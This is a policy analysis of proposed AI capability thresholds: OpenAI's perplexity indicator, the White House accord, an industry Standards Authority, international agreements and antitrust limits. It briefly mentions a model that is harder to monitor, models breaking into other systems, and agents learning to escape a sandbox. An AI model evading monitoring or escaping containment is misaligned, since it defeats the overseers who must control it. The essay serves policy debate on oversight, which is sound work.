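OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a common numerical indicator. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although they show competitors where the company stands.

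Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *n* tokens its average loss in bits is

*L = −(1/n) × (log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ)*

and its perplexity is *2ᴸ*. Suppose a model gave the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Its losses are 1, 2, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2, so its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

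Eight days later OpenAI proposed a rule that would use this measure. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show at each successive threshold that they had sufficient safeguards before going further. The proposal has no legal force, and no other company has to follow it.

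According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from ai-today.org, OpenAI would use perplexity and other tests to judge when a model had reached a threshold. The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor the model. But OpenAI did not give a number for the first threshold or specify what evidence would pass the check.

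Both omissions matter. A strict monitoring check might have delayed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company found harder to monitor than its predecessor, while a lenient one might delay nothing. The summary also says the limits would rise as people became more capable and more confident about safety. If people who use AI tools count as more capable, each new model could raise the limit for the next one. In a commentary that shares OpenAI's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is harsh, since OpenAI has at least published a measure that others can criticise, but he has a point until someone supplies the numbers.

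### Would perplexity be a good shared indicator?

Perplexity has a clear advantage over training computation, which SB 53 uses to decide which models it covers. Companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, and perplexity should reflect many of those gains, while a limit on computation would miss them. Tenobrus, who works at the testing organisation METR but was giving a personal opinion, made this argument. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on. Mowshowitz quotes both in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

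He also supports publishing the figures, but sees two problems. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scores from different companies also may not be comparable.

OpenAI's history shows how serious the pretraining problem is. Mowshowitz reads the company's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. OpenAI first treated a model as High for biological weapons during those years, so a cut-off based on perplexity alone could have missed the change. It would have been more useful in 2026, because the graph also shows a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

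A company near a perplexity limit could also exploit this gap. It could stop improving its pretraining, spend the money on later training, and release a far more capable model with the same score. OpenAI's plan to also use other tests is therefore essential. But once companies use those tests to judge whether a model is dangerous, they again disagree about which tests to use.

Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because companies cut text into tokens differently and perplexity is based on the average loss per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200 bits, but one company's method cuts it into 600 tokens and the other's into 500, the models will have different perplexities.

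| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 1,200 bits | 1,200 bits |
| Tokens | 600 | 500 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 bits | 2.4 bits |
| Perplexity | 4.0 | 5.3 |

If the rule required extra safeguards below a perplexity of 5, only company A would need them. A similar problem arose when two states counted repeat tests differently in calculating positivity. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which is the same for both companies, would make their results comparable.

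Differences in training data are harder to deal with. A model trained mostly on computer code will be worse at predicting the text of novels, but it may pose a greater hacking risk. A fair comparison would need one set of test passages that no company had trained on, and someone outside the companies to keep it secret. OpenAI acknowledges that its own set of unseen text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

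Even perfectly comparable scores would not measure the danger directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Test positivity was known to track, if imperfectly, how many people were infected, but a perplexity score does not show whether a model can help someone make a virus. It would therefore work best as a trigger for closer testing.

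Mowshowitz wants other companies to publish their scores, even if outsiders can at first compare only models from the same family. He notes that Anthropic says it prefers capability tests but has not named a concrete alternative. Two of the leading companies therefore agree that they need a shared measure, but not on what kind.

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but would not release it publicly. Secrecy helps because companies cannot train a model to pass a test they have never seen. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the cut-off. Without a published cut-off, outsiders cannot tell whether officials hold companies to the same standard.

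### The White House accord

Reports use two names for the document six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it an accord, and its formal title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The two names almost certainly refer to the same document, since the descriptions give the same date, the same number of companies, and the same combination of internal controls, audits and board oversight.

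The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. According to Duball, they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from breaking into other systems. Outside assessors would check these controls, and an independent committee of each company's board would review reports on them.

Power for oversight staff may be the most valuable item on that list. Duball cites a New York Times report that people at OpenAI raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company ignored them.

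The accord is voluntary. Trump described it as "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start". The accord left room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

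The White House set the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The auditors will therefore start up to a month before anyone tells them what to check. That does little harm if they spend January learning how the companies work. Missing the January deadline would do more harm, because each auditor might then agree on a separate standard with the company paying it.

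Even complete control standards would not be danger thresholds, because they could require a company to watch its models closely without settling which models are too dangerous to release or when the company should stop. One advantage of standards that apply to every frontier model is that a company cannot avoid them by deciding that its model falls just below a cut-off.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomed the commitment as a step towards self-regulation but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks self-regulation is the wrong approach. He told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

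### A regulator run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a permanent body to set common standards. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The name is tentative, and the body has no legal status yet.

According to Stan, the proposed body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Common testing standards could settle many disagreements about what a biology score means. Certification would also help with the accord, but the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December, and the body may not exist by then.

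The companies took the idea from FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA works partly because the law supports it. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

The Standards Authority would have no government oversight, and nobody has said what powers it would have over its members. A company that disliked a ruling might leave. The three companies first wanted a body under federal supervision. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so the companies do not deserve all the blame for the weaker version.

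OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also called for harmonized transparency rules and for stronger public institutions to test models before release. It promised proposals on slowing the pace of development, and the perplexity plan appears to be one of them. A company can ask for regulation that it expects never to arrive, so OpenAI's actions in the Standards Authority will be better evidence of what it wants.

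### Agreements between countries

In May 2024, 27 nations agreed at the Seoul summit to work on shared thresholds. Two and a half years later, international agreements still contain no shared threshold.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no common risk limits or deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

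The warnings could still be useful. If one company finds that its agents have learned to escape a sandbox, others can check their own models within days, without first agreeing on a threshold. But the promise of outside testing adds little, because each company decides for itself when such testing is appropriate.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. The compact, which is only a proposal, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles in place before Britain passes its own AI law.

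The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum for common thresholds than the Paris Call. But its members act by consensus, so either country could remove anything it disliked. Members might agree on principles for disclosure, but they seem much less likely to agree on a numerical threshold that could force an American or Chinese company to stop training.

The six companies in the White House accord and the three behind the Standards Authority are all American, so their standards would not cover the best open-weight models, which Chinese companies make. The standards could still reduce accidents inside American companies and misuse of the strongest models.

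### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

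Several executives can support the same policy without agreeing to anything, so the subscribers may struggle to prove their claim. But the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep its safety staff away from a rival's. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk to each other about safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

Both could be right, because the legal risk depends on which part of the criterion the companies share. If they agree only on how to measure uplift, each can still release whatever it likes, and customers lose nothing. A shared cut-off is riskier, especially if every company must delay a model that reaches it. An agreement to pause training comes closest to what the law forbids, since it directly reduces what customers can buy.

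Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its rule against competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

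Government supervision can protect an industry agreement from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed stockbrokers to fix their commissions because Congress had put the SEC in charge of reviewing them. The Standards Authority lost a similar protection when the plan for federal oversight failed. Without it, the Authority would be safest writing tests and certifying auditors, and would take more legal risk by telling its members when to stop.

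Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because companies allowed to coordinate on safety could also use that permission to keep out smaller rivals. Guidance could list the kinds of cooperation regulators accept, such as sharing test methods and incident reports, but customers could still sue.

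A law that set the threshold itself would largely avoid the problem, because obeying the same law is not an agreement between companies. The companies can share tests with little legal risk, but they probably need Congress to impose a shared duty to stop.
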